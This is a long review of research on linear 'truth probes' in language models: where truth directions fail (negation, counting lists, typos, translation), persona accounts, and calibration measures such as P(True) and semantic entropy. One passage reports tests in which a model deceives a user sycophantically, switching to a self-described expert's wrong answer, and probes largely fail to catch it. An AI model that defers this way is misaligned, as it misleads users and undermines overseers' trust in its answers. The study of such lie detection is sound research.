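The researchers looked for the two phases in a model trained on ordinary text, using saved copies of Pythia-6.9B. They gave the model groups of four CounterFact statements, with the first three either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model's top choice completed the fourth statement correctly, and how well a probe could tell whether the first three were true or false. The entropy gap is how much more spread out the model's prediction was after false statements than after true ones.

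| Training step | Correct completions | Entropy gap | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.83 |

In Pythia, as in the small models, the entropy gap keeps growing after memorisation slows down, but there is no clear initial phase of memorisation alone. By step 3,000, the entropy gap had reached 42% of its final size, and the rate of correct completions only 28% of its final level. The researchers suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds gradually over many layers. The one-layer model shows that prediction alone can produce a truth signal, but large models probably produce theirs in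 some other way.

Llama-3-8B is sensitive to false context, as the hypothesis predicts. In sentences about the language a person speaks, the correct answer was on average 4.55 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. A drop from 0.80 to 0.18 would be about that size. This is only modest support for the hypothesis, because language models tend to continue any pattern in a prompt, including a run of wrong answers.

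The researchers also steered Llama by adding three times the difference in means between true and false statements to its hidden states in layer 11. This generally made the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. But they report no comparison with a random direction or a direction fitted to likely text. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, a direction fitted to likely text also had large effects.

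*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that models use the signal from one sentence when they process the next. In pairs such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet", moving the hidden state of the first sentence along a truth direction also moved the second sentence along that direction. This fits with models carrying a signal forward, but the signal was not clean, since unrelated sentences often shifted the probes' outputs too.

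### Truth or remembered surprise

A signal of this kind has a different purpose from the likelihood of the sentence just read. Once the model has reached "Churchill's nationality", its output no longer includes the probability it gave to "Rome" a moment earlier. The earlier mismatch now matters only if it changes what to expect about Churchill.

However, the artificial data cannot show that the signal is more than a record of surprise. In those examples, false attributes are always unlikely and true ones always likely, so remembering that the last attribute was unexpected would work just as well as remembering that it was false. Ordinary text can be surprising for many reasons that have little to do with the writer's reliability, such as a rare word or a change of topic. A model that distinguished falsehood from other kinds of surprise should predict text better. There is therefore reason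 to expect training to favour the distinction, but Ravfogel and colleagues did not test whether it does.

A simple comparison of the stored country with the one in the text fails when the sentence is negated. It would classify "The city of Paris is not in France" as true because the countries match. Marks and Tegmark's probes avoided this error when their training included negated statements, which suggests that large models also compute something that takes the "not" into account.

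### Truthful and untruthful personas

Joshi, Rando and colleagues earlier proposed a related explanation in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). They treat training text as the work of many sources, some of which resemble each other. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, agree on many facts and write in a similar style. A model could learn to recognise such a group, which they call a persona, and continue a text as a member of that group would.

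Their first piece of evidence comes from a linear probe that read the hidden states of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, while it processed a question. Before the model began its answer, the probe could predict whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 0.65. (F1 combines the share of the probe's "truthful" predictions that are right with the share of truthful answers it finds, and a perfect score is 1.) This result is hard to explain by saying that the model compares a stated fact with its memory, because the question may not state a fact. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe picked up the question's style or a false assumption in it.

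They also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions. Human judges then rated 58% of its answers to unrelated questions from the same dataset truthful, up from 32%. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 7%. Training on ordinary trivia did not improve truthfulness, so practice at answering questions cannot account for the gain. However, many questions in the dataset contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer, so the model may have partly learned to disagree. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

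In a third experiment, small transformers learned arithmetic from several artificial sources. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one to call true. In one version of the data, some sources nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. The model then extended a new source's habits to an operator for which it had no examples from that source. In another version, each source used the true meanings for a different set of operators, and the model did not generalise this way. It even predicted false answers from the most truthful new source, because the most similar source in its training data had used the false meaning of that operator.

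Probes on the model from the first version could predict both the true and the false answer just before the model wrote either. For the four new sources, they were 92 to 100% accurate on the true answer and 79 to 96% on the false one, whereas probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. The model had apparently computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the source. Ravfogel and colleagues' models have no false answer to compute, because their false attributes are random, so they can only become less confident after a false statement.

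The two accounts differ mainly in how a model detects falsehood. In the arithmetic data, a token identifies the source of each equation, much as style might in real text. In Ravfogel and colleagues' data, only the facts themselves are informative. A check against memory, unlike style, can explain why probes separate "The city of Chicago is in Canada" from the same sentence with "Toronto". The persona account better explains effects that appear before anyone has made a claim. Real models could well use both kinds of evidence.

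Later work gives personas a wider role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes a "persona selection model", according to which a language model constantly selects the persona that best fits the context. For example, training a model on archaic bird names led it to adopt the persona of someone living in the 1800s.

### When a common falsehood counts as true

In both accounts, "true" means something narrower than factually correct. For Ravfogel and colleagues, the true attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in the training data. If most documents repeat a myth, the model will store the myth, and an accurate correction will produce the mismatch. In the arithmetic experiment, one meaning of an operator was true only because the researchers had picked it at random. The model could learn that there were two groups of sources, but it could not learn which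 one was "truthful".

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours correct answers when errors are equally common. The training data contained each mathematical problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct answer with the combined probability of all the possible errors, so that 50% means no preference. Comparing it with a single error would make a model that merely copies frequencies seem to prefer correct answers. If the errors take ten equally common forms, such a model gives the correct answer a probability of one half and each error one twentieth.

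In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct answer received 59.0% of the probability when errors were random and 48.8% when they all followed one consistent false rule. The small shortfall from 50% came mostly from the length of the answers. Models with 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results, 56.6% and 49.3%. The correct answer did receive more probability than one other false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, so a consistent error isn't always as probable as the correct answer. These output probabilities don't show what the hidden states represent, but they do suggest what a model is likely to store as the standard answer.

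A popular myth is more like the consistent false rule than like random errors, because people repeat it in much the same form. It may also be more common than the truth. When 60% of the solutions in Krestnikov's data followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, that rose to 90%.

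## Where truth directions stop working

If a model can store a popular myth as the standard answer, a probe that succeeds on textbook facts may be detecting what is commonly believed rather than what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised this objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, soon after the first truth probes appeared. They also found that the probes failed on sentences containing "not". Later studies found further failures on counting problems, lies that please a user and text with typos. Some failures occur because the probe has learned the wrong feature from its training statements. In other cases the model's hidden states contain little information about truth, which is a more serious problem for the idea of a truth signal.

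### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on LLaMA 30b (33 billion parameters). They then negated statements from two of the topics, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracies across three late layers.

| Classifier's training | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
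|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements on other topics | 0.81–0.83 | 0.37–0.41 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.43–0.56 |
| All affirmative statements, plus negated ones on the other topic | – | 0.53–0.60 | – | 0.57–0.63 |

In the second row, the training data included affirmative versions of the test statements, along with several hundred examples of negation. The classifiers still did only a little better than chance.

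An accuracy of 0.37 is more informative than one of 0.50, because reversing the classifier's answers would make 63% of them correct. The classifiers had evidently learned something that stays the same when "not" is added to a sentence. It could be whether the words "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together, or the likelihood of the text.

Contrast-consistent search, the method that needs no labels, did no better on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The probes met the consistency condition almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57%. In two of the three layers, they had only learned to detect the negation. At the last layer, for example, they gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. Burns and colleagues had subtracted each group's average to prevent this, but the subtraction did not work here.

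More varied training data would probably fix the negation problem, as Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge. Their other objection is harder to answer. Researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they are sure of, so they leave out claims like "France is hexagonal" and anything that experts dispute. The remaining true statements are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe for any of these properties would score about as well as a probe for truth. Training without labels doesn't solve this problem, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is not also add up to one. A probe for that combination therefore satisfies the consistency condition too.

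Common misconceptions can partly show whether a probe tracks truth or popular belief, because they are widely believed but false. A probe trained on plain facts should label them false if it has learned truth, and true if it has learned popularity. But models learn from what people write, so a probe that labels a misconception true may be correctly reading a model that is itself mistaken.

### A direction that flips with negation

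Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negated statements with two directions. One is a general truth direction, which separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The other also separates them, but it points the opposite way for negated statements. If *g* is the general direction and *f* the one that flips, the hidden state at the end of a statement is roughly:

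*h* = μ + τ × *g* + τ × *p* × *f*

Here μ is the average hidden state for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

In a simplified example, μ is zero, *g* is (1, 0) and *f* is (0, 2). "Berlin is the capital of Germany" is true and affirmative, so its hidden state is *g* + *f*, or (1, 2). "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" is false and negated, so its hidden state is −*g* + *f*, or (−1, 2). If a researcher fits a difference in means to affirmative statements only, the true ones average (1, 2) and the false ones average (−1, −2), so the direction is (2, 4). The first Berlin sentence then scores 2 + 8 = 10 and the second scores −2 + 8 = 6. Both scores are positive, so the probe classifies both sentences as true. Among negated statements, the difference in means is (2, −4). Averaging the two differences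 gives (2, 0), which lies along *g* and classifies both Berlin sentences correctly.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this effect in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on new affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.95 on negated statements about new facts. The model was the same in both tests, so the low score came from the choice of direction. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in several larger models, including LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B. Their probe classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and also transferred to lies a model told in more realistic scenarios.

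The flipping direction is naturally linked to likelihood. The product τ × *p* is 1 for both Berlin sentences because it depends on whether the sentence would be true without the "not". In statements this simple, that is nearly the same as whether "Berlin" and "Germany" belong together. Likelihood behaves similarly. Marks and Tegmark found that its correlation with truth changed from positive to negative when they negated their statements. A probe that had learned likelihood or word association would therefore lie mostly along *f*, so *g* is the better candidate for a separate truth signal.

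The general direction may still be a mixture of narrower features. In an online discussion, a reader suggested that it could include a feature that marks true statements in other languages but false ones in French, which would make the probe likely to fail on French text. The research team conceded that it could not rule this out, but noted that the direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and different final punctuation.

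Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the failure on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones in models ranging from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, and found more consistent directions in the more capable models. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as a success. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since Marks and Tegmark's probe for plain city statements did much worse on negated ones in LLaMA-2-70B than in the 13B version.

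### Layers, tasks and instructions

Some of these disagreements may arise because researchers probe different layers. Poulis and colleagues trained a linear probe on plain city statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes classified new statements of that kind almost perfectly. On negated city statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and became high only in the middle layers.

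This reversal suggests that by layer 4 the model has computed whether the city and the country match, but has not yet combined this with the "not". The relative strength of the two directions changes over the same layers. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had examined, each explained about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions reflect a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of its hidden states. The change is also hard to explain if the probe detects likelihood, because in the later layers its output tracks truth even where the wording makes true statements less likely.

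Probes failed in a different way on harder tasks. One set contained statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on this set reached an AUROC of only 0.82, while one trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on it. Two-city lists are easy because the model can check each city separately. Performance dropped once the lists had three cities, and longer lists made little further difference. Arithmetic showed the same pattern. Probes did well on single operations like "37 + 15 = 52", but a probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

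Poulis and colleagues argue that an inability to count does not explain the failed transfer, since a probe trained on the five-city lists can recover the truth. But that probe scores 0.82, well below the near-perfect scores on simple facts, and they did not check whether the model itself could answer these questions. A model that reads a list once may not have finished counting by the full stop, in which case a probe could not find the answer there.

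One of their results supports a general truth signal more strongly than the failures count against it. At layer 25, a probe trained only on single arithmetic operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three sets: plain city statements, negated ones, and pairs of cities joined by "and". Because AUROC can't exceed 1, the score on the negated statements was at least 0.88. True equations are presumably more likely than false ones, so a probe that had learned likelihood from arithmetic should have failed on the negated city statements.

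Adding instructions to the prompt also changes the truth direction. The researchers compared bare statements with a prompt that asks whether the statement is correct and ends in "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions from the two prompts were nearly orthogonal in some layers, while differently worded questions gave similar directions. When the researchers kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions again resembled those from the bare statement. An unrelated opening sentence followed by "Answer:" also shifted the directions, but less. Much of the change therefore seems to come from where the probe reads the hidden state. Just before an answer, the hidden state has to encode the model's reply, and it may do so along a different direction from the model's earlier assessment of the statement.

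Background text has a similar effect in early layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth vectors with and without added context in four models. The two were roughly orthogonal in early layers and converged in the middle ones. Context also generally increased the separation between true and false statements.

### Kinds of truth and kinds of lying

Cities and sums cover only a small part of what people call true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth:

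- definitional, as in "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, as in the boiling point of water at sea level
- logical, as in what follows from two premises
- fictional, as in "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, where the positive examples describe acceptable conduct, such as telling a jury the correct information

A linear probe trained on any one of these five varied sets of statements worked well on the other four. The probes could still be tracking likelihood, because the false statements in all five sets may be less likely as text than the true ones. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements, so a shared style could also have helped the probes work across sets.

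The same probes failed almost completely on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, the model answered a science question, then got the same question from a user who claimed expertise and named an answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as a sycophantic lie. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so true statements counted as the lies.

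These labels measure honesty towards the user, which is different from truth. In the pretence test, a perfect truth probe should have scored an AUROC near 0, because every true statement was labelled a "lie". A score near 0.5 suggests that the prompt disrupted the truth signal, or that the probe picked up a mixture of truth and expectation. In the sycophancy test, a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed its assessment instead of lying, in which case its hidden states would contain no sign of a falsehood.

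A single probe trained on all the sets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists even when probes trained on one set fail on another. However, the combined data included the pretence test, where true statements count as lies. A direction that works on both that test and ordinary facts cannot track literal truth, and is closer to a measure of honesty.

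The general truth direction may not be a single feature of the model. Suppose one number in the hidden state marks factual errors and another marks agreement with a mistaken user. Their sum would detect both, even if the model never combines them. Ying and colleagues consider this explanation, and their steering results fit it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering along directions for particular kinds of truth raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Both effects are very small.

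The researchers also offer a reason why truth directions from different tasks can look unrelated and still work on each other's statements. Cosine similarity treats every coordinate equally, even those that barely vary. They weighted it by Σ, which describes how the hidden states in the test data vary:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / (√(*a*ᵀΣ*a*) × √(*b*ᵀΣ*b*))

For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8 and seem almost opposed. But if the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, weighting by variance gives a similarity of (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or 0.83, and the two probes rank statements in much the same order. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary one explained 56%. A low cosine similarity between two truth directions is therefore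 weak evidence that a model stores two separate notions of truth.

Part of the gap between how well probes detect sycophantic lies and how well they detect other falsehoods appears during the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethical had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

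### Unusual wording

In most of these experiments, a probe failed when researchers applied it to new statements. Haller and colleagues avoided this by training a new probe on each altered version of a dataset. The alterations included typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation and translation. They used average perplexity to estimate how far each version was from the model's training data. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they checked this estimate against the frequency of six-token sequences in that data and found a correlation of −0.69.

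The slope of a line fitted to AUROC against perplexity measures how fast the AUROC fell from its starting value of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements. A more negative slope means a faster decline. In Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was −0.43 for the linear probe, about the same for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for P(True). The table gives the non-linear probe's slopes for five of the ten models, on these statements and on three sets of questions: common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), questions that often need some reasoning (OpenBookQA) and exam questions in many subjects (MMLU).

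| Model | Azaria and Mitchell | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

Haller and colleagues describe the decline as consistent across models, but in the Gemma models it is often slight or absent. The sizes of the slopes are also hard to interpret. The researchers call them standardised, but some are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with one predictor because it equals the correlation. If perplexity varied less in the largest model, the same loss of AUROC would give a steeper slope there. The table is therefore weak evidence that larger models are more fragile.

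The researchers conclude that the models' knowledge is itself fragile and tied to familiar phrasing. A model might also know the fact but have trouble interpreting an unusual sentence.

The translation results are the best support for the fragile-knowledge reading. The models separated true from false much less well in French and Spanish, as measured by AUROC, although perplexity did not measurably rise. Errors by the translation software could explain some of this decline. The researchers also point out that the decline was about as steep on MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly (−0.67) as on the full set (−0.53). But the model had answered those questions in their original wording, which doesn't show that it could understand the altered versions.

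The choice of layer is a reason to doubt that the model's knowledge is fragile. Haller and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the original statements and used the same layer for the altered ones. If a model needs more layers to decode a garbled sentence, the truth signal may appear later than the layer they probed. Researchers could test this by asking the model to rewrite each altered statement in ordinary English and by probing every layer. If the rewrites were correct but the probes still failed on the altered text at every layer, fragile knowledge would be the better explanation.

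Neither reading implies that the probes measure likelihood. Typos make both true and false statements less likely, and the noise they add would weaken a likelihood detector as well as a truth detector. Negation did not lower the AUROC of the new probes, but this doesn't show whether they track truth or likelihood either, because a probe trained afresh on negated statements can learn that the less likely ones are true. The perplexity-matched statements of Servedio and colleagues are a better test. Haller and colleagues do show that a probe's success on cleanly written statements is weak evidence that it will work on messy text.

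### Statements the model cannot judge

A model may also have no basis for calling a statement true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that most probes have no category for such statements. Under their definition, a statement is true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation enough, and neither if both fall short. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, and a model's support is 0.2 for a claim about an unknown town and 0.1 for its negation. A probe with a single output has to treat support for the negation as one minus support for the claim, so it would report 0.8 for the negation and call the claim false.

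A related problem is that researchers label statements true or false regardless of whether the model knows the facts. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never learned where Bissau is cannot represent it as false. If a probe classified the statement as true, researchers would count that as an error. Vicidomini's results suggest that such gaps in knowledge lower probe scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts correctly, and a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on that dataset, compared with 0.99 on 45 well-known facts.

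To find the third class, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They trained three linear probes, one each for true, false and neither. These probes can use the tokens that complete the claim, such as the name of the country, instead of the final full stop. The method then converts the probes' scores into a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The set can include two labels when the scores don't clearly favor one.

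A study of 16 models found a signal for "neither true nor false" that was distinct from the signals for true and false, which were not mirror images of each other. Common probes sometimes did worse than asking the model directly.

The third signal may be a response to unfamiliar names. "Staakess" and "Marbate" are invented places, but they are also rare strings, so likelihood could help to identify statements about them. Fiction would be a better test, because Frodo is a familiar name with no real-world facts attached to it. Ying and colleagues' probes handled true and false statements about fiction much as they handled ordinary facts. A model may therefore separate what it has read about from what it hasn't, more than it separates claims that have a truth value from claims that don't.

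### Failures of the probe and failures of the signal

When a truth probe fails on one kind of text, researchers can train a new probe on hidden states from the same kind of text. If the new probe succeeds, the hidden states contained the information and the old probe missed it. Negation is the clearest case. Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers stayed close to chance even after training on several hundred negated statements, but the probes that Haller and colleagues trained afresh on negated statements did as well as those for the original, un-negated statements. New probes also succeed on sycophantic lies, although they may be detecting conflict with the user rather than falsehood.

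New probes did not fully restore accuracy on five-city lists, misspelt text or translations, because the signal itself is weaker there, at least at the layers that researchers probed. This limits where a truth signal is available, but it does not show that the signal tracks likelihood instead of truth where it exists. To show that, even the best probes would have to fail on statements where truth and likelihood conflict. Marks and Tegmark's probes, trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities, classified negated statements about translations almost perfectly.

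Retraining a probe on more undisputed facts does not resolve the objection about common belief. The probe can still learn which statements are widely believed instead of which are true, because the added facts leave the two just as hard to tell apart.

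## When output probabilities track correctness

The probes described so far mostly classify statements that the model did not write. When a model answers a question, its output probabilities may also indicate whether the answer is correct. The likelihood of a single string is a poor guide to correctness because it depends on the wording. But a probability that covers every wording of an answer can come close to the actual rate of correct answers, at least before developers train the model to be a chatbot. A hidden-state probe adds information only if it predicts correctness better than such measures do.

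### Measuring calibration

A single answer is either right or wrong, so researchers can check calibration only over groups of answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sort answers by confidence, divide them into ten groups of equal size, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. The average gap is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

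ECE = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here *N* is the number of groups. The table shows a small example with thirty answers in three groups.

| Ten answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Most confident | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15) / 3, or about 0.08. This model is overconfident in every group.

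A measure of confidence can have a low ECE and still not be useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its right and wrong answers get the same confidence. The AUROC does not measure calibration, so some studies report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Poor calibration and poor separation of right from wrong answers both raise the Brier score, so lower is better, and a model that gives every answer 50% confidence scores 0.25.

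### The probability of the answer's tokens

The simplest confidence measure is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Its main weakness is surface form competition, in which strings with the same meaning compete for a fixed amount of probability (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). One of the paper's examples asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option, but a language model will put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is not on the list, so "puddle" may beat "whirlpool bath". GPT-3 likewise preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but preferred "Canada" when the other option was "U.S. of A."

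Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral prompt, and that "puddle" has probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0005. The ratios are 100 and 4, so the method chooses "whirlpool bath" even though "puddle" is more likely after the question. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on a set of common-sense questions and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on a set of easy science questions, so it sometimes removes useful information.

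Competition between wordings also can't explain every wrong choice. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this competition can change the outcome only if the strings missing from the list hold more probability than the gap between the top two options. If "puddle" has 0.10, "whirlpool bath" has 0.05 and all unlisted strings together have 0.04, "whirlpool bath" would still rank below "puddle" with all of the unlisted probability added, because its total would be 0.09.

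Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem by labelling the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and reading the probability of each letter, which has only one wording. In this format, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, including TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

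A letter's probability still reflects only how that option compares with the others listed, so a model can rank four answers well without being able to judge any one of them alone. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

### P(True) and "P(I know)"

P(True) tests that second ability. The model writes an answer to a question. A new prompt then repeats the question, gives the proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". Because the answer is now part of the prompt, rare wording no longer lowers the score directly.

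Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With twenty examples in the prompt, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped further on short questions. That gain may come partly from counting, because the model gives a high probability to an answer that appears three times in five samples.

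Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate from the question alone "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They trained the whole network to predict these labels, using an extra output added at the last token. P(IK) is therefore between an output probability and a hidden-state probe.

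The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter version worked on trivia and other tasks. The last two columns are for a version trained on the first four tasks but not on the word problems.

| Task | AUROC, trivia training | Brier score, trivia training | AUROC, wider training | Brier score, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
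| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

In arithmetic, the trivia-trained version ranked questions very well, but its Brier score shows that it assigned the wrong probabilities. On the last words of passages, it did worse than always assigning a probability of 50% would have.

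To test whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is for anyone, the researchers trained two models on different text and looked at the questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's average P(IK) was 0.46 to 0.48 on the questions that only it got right, and 0.41 on those that only the other got right. So P(IK) depends somewhat on the particular model, but general difficulty probably accounts for most of it. P(IK) also depends on the prompt. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopaedia article with the answer.

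### Entropy over meanings

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with competing wordings by adding them up. They sample ten answers to a question and record the probability of each. A second language model then checks whether each pair of answers entail each other in the context of the question, and answers that do go into the same group. Adding the probabilities within each group gives the probability of a meaning, P(*c*), and the semantic entropy is:

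SE = −Σ P(*c*) ln P(*c*)

Entropy is low when the probability is concentrated on one outcome and high when many outcomes are about equally likely. Suppose a model gives four strings the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy over strings is about 1.28 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which suggests high uncertainty. But if the first three strings are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", and the fourth is "Lyon", the two meanings have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is only about 0.33. If the four strings named four different cities, the semantic entropy would also be about 1.28.

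The researchers tested whether semantic entropy could predict wrong answers in 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.698 for P(True). The comparison with string entropy is particularly informative because both measures use the model's own answers and their probabilities, and only the grouping differs. About a tenth of a point of AUROC was therefore lost to differences in wording. A version that ignores the probabilities and simply counts the answers in each group did about as well. (In practice, sampling ten answers is slow, so researchers have also trained probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states.)

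The grouping depends on a judgement about what counts as the same answer. In one example, the model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, and the method treated this as uncertainty although the question only needed the year. More fundamentally, semantic entropy detects only arbitrary errors, where a model gives different answers on different attempts. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time, the entropy is low even though the answer is wrong.

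### Why predicting text produces calibrated answers

Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, and nothing in it mentions confidence in an answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain how calibration can arise anyway. Suppose that, among questions where a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer in all its wordings, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Predicting whether the right answer is the favoured one then costs the model an average of:

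−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats

If the model lowered the 70% to 60%, the loss would be −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or 0.673. Long training should correct the miscalibration, since doing so is an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve its predictions.

To make the adjustment, a model has to lower the probability of every wording of the favoured answer, beginning with the first token. Before writing anything, it therefore has to estimate how likely it is to give that answer. This is easy when the question asks for a capital city, but hard when it requires a long calculation. The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer immediately, but not for models that reason first or that developers have trained with rewards.

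These predictions largely held in more than 650 evaluations, which sampled 50 answers to each trivia or mathematics question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Those small models were often wrong, but they also spread their probability over more answers. Base models became underconfident when they worked through mathematics problems step by step. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

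Because the loss depends on the answers in the training text, this process calibrates a model to what people write, including any popular myths.

### Why a calibrated model still writes falsehoods

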